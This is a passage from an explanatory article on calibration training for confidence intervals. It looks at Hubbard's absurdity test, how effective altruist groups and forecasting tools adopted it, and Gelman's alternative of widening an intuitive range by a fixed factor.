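This argument is weaker than the first. If the course had simply lowered each person's general confidence, the analysts whose confidence fell most on one task should also have shown the largest fall on the other. The changes in overconfidence were not significantly correlated either (−0.10). But twenty questions give only a rough measure of how much one person has changed, so a modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed.

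The course itself gives people reasons to become less confident. Kelly and Mandel found that it spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence. People taking it repeatedly hear that they are probably overconfident, and are asked why their answers might be wrong but not why they might be right. The advice to start with extremely wide ranges also encourages lower confidence.

Other training may do more. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. When they compared similar students, they found that less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. However, common accuracy measures for probability forecasts penalise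 overconfidence, so scores can improve merely because people become less confident. The students also gave probabilities rather than ranges.

Kelly and Mandel had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from taking a similar test twice, though that seems unlikely to explain a rise of about 36 points. The second test came too soon after the course to show whether the effect lasts. The analysts also learned several methods and received feedback on six tests, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from starting with a wide range.

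Becoming less confident helps people whose ranges are much too narrow, but it can make ranges too wide for people who were already calibrated or who need less correction than the course gives them. After the course, 20 of the 70 analysts had a hit rate of either 0% or 100% on their ranges, though Kelly and Mandel don't say how many had each. A calibrated person would get all 20 ranges right about 12% of the time, so a calibrated group of 70 should include eight or nine perfect scores. If all 20 of these analysts had perfect scores, some were probably giving ranges that were too wide, and the other 50 had an average hit rate of only about 64%.

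## Use in forecasting and effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how their money and time can do the most good, and they often have to choose between projects whose effects nobody has measured. *Making practical estimates in cases of large uncertainty* (2013), by the charity Giving What We Can, argues that ignoring every uncertain estimate would be hopelessly counterproductive, but that the charity's researchers shouldn't forget the uncertainty either.

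Around the start of 2014, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, estimated the future donations of 39 people who had changed their plans because of its work and were earning money to give away. Its best guess was about £2 million over three years, with an 80% interval of £500,000 to £4 million. The top five donors alone expected to give £2.1 million, but some of the 39 might drop out, and a few people accounted for much of the total. Readers given only the best guess wouldn't have known that donations could realistically be as low as £500,000.

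### The LessWrong post

The absurdity test had reached the effective altruism community by 25 April 2013, when Benjamin Todd, who led 80,000 Hours for ten years, described it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. His post, *How to calibrate your confidence intervals* (Todd, 2013), gives short instructions for the equivalent bet, the absurdity test, the separate-bounds question, and pros and cons. Todd took them almost word for word from *Estimation*, a longer 80,000 Hours article. It names no author, but Todd wrote that "we" had prepared it.

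The article opens with questions that most people first answer with "I don't know", such as how many malaria nets a £1,000 donation would buy. Hubbard uses the absurdity test for such questions, but the forum's version of his advice differs from the one in his book.

| | Hubbard's second edition | 80,000 Hours article | Todd's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting range | Finite, such as $1,000 to $10 billion | "Maybe" minus infinity to plus infinity | The same as the article |
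| Result of half a day's training | 75% of people calibrated, another 10% significantly better | 90% of people can improve | 90% of people become almost perfect |
| Goal for 90% intervals | 90% correct | 90% correct | "100% accuracy" |

The infinite starting range matters least. Nobody can move inward from infinity gradually, so the estimator still has to think of an absurd finite value. That could be an advantage, because Epley and Gilovich found that people reported adjusting only from values they had come up with themselves.

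Aiming for 100% accuracy is a mistake. Todd may have meant perfect calibration, but a reader who took him literally would keep widening their ranges until every range contained the true value. The absurdity test makes this easy, since the reader can leave the bounds at their absurd starting values.

The article's worked example asks when Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The first range, 1925 to 1945, misses the true year, 1921. After applying the techniques, 80,000 Hours widened the range to 1890 to 1960, partly because Einstein might still have been working after 1960. The new range is 3.5 times as wide and contains the answer. It also includes the 1890s, which are impossible because the first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901, but someone would need to know that date to recognize those years as absurd.

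Replies to Todd show that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, knew Hubbard's work, though Todd had heard that CFAR and LessWrong readers mostly didn't. A CFAR staff member said the book had been circulating there a few months earlier, and another commenter had told CFAR's leaders about the calibration exercises the previous September.

Two other replies raise problems with setting the bounds. One commenter, estimating the total length of the three extended *Lord of the Rings* films, was almost certain that each lasted at least three hours. They set the lower bound at nine hours, so nearly all their uncertainty lay at the upper end. Their range has the same flaw as a factory estimate that starts at the price of the equipment.

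One commenter couldn't tell 90% confidence from 95%, because both felt "really likely". This is a problem for the absurdity test, because a 1% chance that the true value lies beyond a bound may also feel the same as a 5% chance.

### What the grantmakers adopted

Effective altruists took up Hubbard's feedback exercises more visibly than his absurdity test. Luke Muehlhauser's *Review of Douglas Hubbard's How to Measure Anything*, posted on LessWrong in August 2013, summarizes at length the book's whole approach to business decisions. Its account of how Hubbard trains estimators includes the equivalent bet, feedback, reasons for and against an estimate, and the separate-bounds question, but leaves out the absurdity test.

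Muehlhauser had recommended a similar method for rough calculations four months earlier, in *Fermi Estimates* (2013). In one example, he has no idea how much television an average 15-year-old watches each day, but is "pretty confident" that it is more than 2 minutes and less than 7 hours. He suggests bounds like these when a single figure is harder to give. They don't have to form a 90% interval, so he doesn't need a rule for when to stop narrowing.

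Muehlhauser later took charge of improving forecasts at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that the organisation's grants depend on uncertain judgments about evidence, about grantees and about what would happen without the money. He attended a shortened version of Hubbard's training online with two people from other organisations. The other two were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions and perfectly calibrated on the last. Muehlhauser found this inspiring, though luck could easily have contributed to two people's scores on one set of questions.

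The post recommends practice with feedback, considering alternatives, breaking problems into parts and combining several people's judgments, but doesn't mention the absurdity test. There was little opportunity to use the test in much of Open Philanthropy's forecasting, because the forecasts were single probabilities, with no bounds to adjust. For example, staff estimated a 20% chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed, and Prieto (2022) describes a staff member who is 70% confident that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year.

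A forecasting tournament tested related advice on randomly chosen participants. Muehlhauser quotes the results from Chang and colleagues (2016). In the first year, 113 forecasters learned to think through scenarios, which included considering the best and worst cases and then forming a 95% interval. They were 11% more accurate than 152 untrained forecasters. Another 119 learned about probability instead, including how to use past frequencies and average several estimates, and were 10% more accurate than the untrained group. Thinking about extremes may have helped, but the scenario training had other parts, and the scores measured the accuracy of probabilities rather than ranges.

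### Apps and courses

Open Philanthropy also paid for a calibration app, Calibrate Your Judgment, which came out in December 2018. Spencer Greenberg, who later interviewed Hubbard on his podcast, led the company that built it. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* (2018) reports that the exercises with ranges seemed the most engaging and perhaps the best for learning. Muehlhauser mentions a tutorial with tips only as an idea for a better app.

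In tips the developers published separately, Muir (2019) advises overconfident people to make a range "a bit bigger than your intuition suggests". This is the reverse of the absurdity test, because the estimator starts with an intuitive range and widens it. Muir also suggests making ten practice estimates to see whether nine of the ranges contain the answer.

Newer tools also combine practice with scoring. *Quantified Intuitions*, a training website, has a game in which people give ranges for facts relevant to effective altruism. *Anki with Uncertainty* describes the site's flashcard add-on, which asks for ranges at randomly chosen confidence levels from 50% to 95%. Users have to learn how much wider a 95% interval should be than a 90% one, which the LessWrong commenter found so hard.

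Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course includes a lecture on calibration training, and one chapter of his notes, *Why Care About Forecasting?*, cites Hubbard's findings. But in *Course Overview*, Steinhardt thinks that after this training, people's worst errors come from missing an important consideration, such as a backlog that has distorted the number of reported Covid cases. If Steinhardt is right, rejecting absurd values would help mainly when it brings such facts to mind.

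### Drawing estimates out of security experts

Ryan McGeehan teaches the absurdity test by name in his guide to estimating security risks. In *Strategy*, he recommends it for getting figures from experts. For example, an interviewer might say that a small child can eat between zero and one million pies in a sitting. The expert feels the urge to correct this and replies that a child can eat at least half a pie and perhaps five "in extraordinary circumstances".

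McGeehan suggests a milder technique for probabilities, in which the interviewer gives every possible outcome the same chance and the expert objects that one should be higher and another lower. Both techniques rely on people finding it easier to correct a figure than to produce one. The answer about the pies isn't yet a 90% interval, because five pies in extraordinary circumstances sounds closer to the most a child could ever eat than to a figure with a 5% chance of being too low.

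Some people don't narrow the absurd range they start with. Tony Martin-Vegue, who works on security risk, tells of an estimator who kept such a range so as never to be wrong. A range that wide is useless for deciding how much to spend on security. A commenter on *A fun estimation test, is it useful?* realised that the trick doesn't always show in an overall hit rate, because one very narrow range can offset nine infinite ones.

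One solution is to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. *AI Calibration Training*, an online game with questions about AI, gives points when a range contains the true value and a bonus when the range is narrow. This discourages absurdly wide ranges, but it may also tempt people to be too precise again, and Dorst and Mandelkern blame that temptation for overprecision. The developers of Calibrate Your Judgment ran into a related problem. According to Muehlhauser, the obvious ways of scoring ranges had counterintuitive properties that made the app worse to use.

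### Starting narrow and widening

In December 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed the opposite of the absurdity test. He suggests giving the range that comes naturally, without worrying much about the confidence level, and then widening it by a fixed factor. He bases the factor on 1969 work by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who found that ranges meant to contain half of the true values contained only a third. On a bell curve, such a range must be 1.56 times as wide to contain half of them, and Gelman rounds this factor to 1.5. Multiplying the widened range by 3 turns it from a 50% interval into a 95% one.

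Gelman tried this on the career passing yards of Tom Brady, an American football quarterback. He calculated that 300 yards a game for 320 games would make 96,000. That sounded like a lot, so he took 100,000 as his upper bound. He chose 20,000 as the lower bound because he found it hard to imagine a smaller figure.

For positive quantities, Gelman widens the range on a logarithmic scale. The centre of his range is about 45,000 yards, and each bound is a factor of 2.24 away from it. Raising 2.24 to the power of 1.5 gives about 3.34, so his 50% interval runs from about 13,000 to 150,000 yards. The true figure, 89,214, lies in both ranges, and Gelman remarked that he hadn't needed to widen the first one.

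His rule for a 95% interval stretches the range to between 1,200 and 1.7 million yards. To reach the top, Brady would have had to average more than 5,000 yards a game over 320 games, which the absurdity test would immediately rule out. The rule goes wrong because it assumes that the first range had only a one-in-three chance of being right. Gelman had chosen bounds near the limit of what he could imagine, much as Hubbard would, so his first range was probably more likely to be right than that.

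Widening therefore works as intended only if the first range has not already been widened. Gelman recognises that people who know their ranges tend to be too narrow may have done this, and the factor would then correct the same error twice. The factor also has to suit the person. One person who replied to Todd proposed doubling every range, on the grounds that basically everyone is overconfident. The table shows the effect of doubling 90% intervals if errors follow a bell curve, using the average hit rates of Hubbard's trainees and of the Canadian analysts who took his course.

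| Group | Hit rate | Widening needed to reach 90% | Hit rate after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts before training | about 38% | 3.3 times | 68% |
| Hubbard's trainees before training | 55% | 2.2 times | 87% |
| Canadian analysts after training | about 74% | 1.5 times | 98% |
| Hubbard's trainees after training | 86% | 1.1 times | 99.7% |

Doubling would work well for Hubbard's untrained clients, but it would leave the untrained analysts overconfident and make both trained groups' ranges too wide. The right factor can also change quickly. Muehlhauser quotes a passage in which Alpert and Raiffa's students missed the true value with 41% of their 98% intervals, and with 23% after one round of feedback. By the same calculation, the factor they needed fell from 2.8 to 1.9.

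Someone can use the absurdity test on their first estimate because it doesn't require a record of past errors. They need to know enough to reject some values and to judge when the true value has only a 5% chance of lying beyond each bound. Widening an initial range instead takes less thought about each quantity, but the estimator needs to know more about how wrong they usually are.

A reply to Gelman describes a method that combines the two. The organisers of a ratings system asked tournament directors to imagine the best and worst new players who might enter, then divided the distance between them by six to get a standard deviation. This worked badly, but dividing by four worked well. On a bell curve, dividing by four treats the imagined extremes as the ends of a 95% interval. To get a 90% interval, the directors would have to narrow the range by about 18%.
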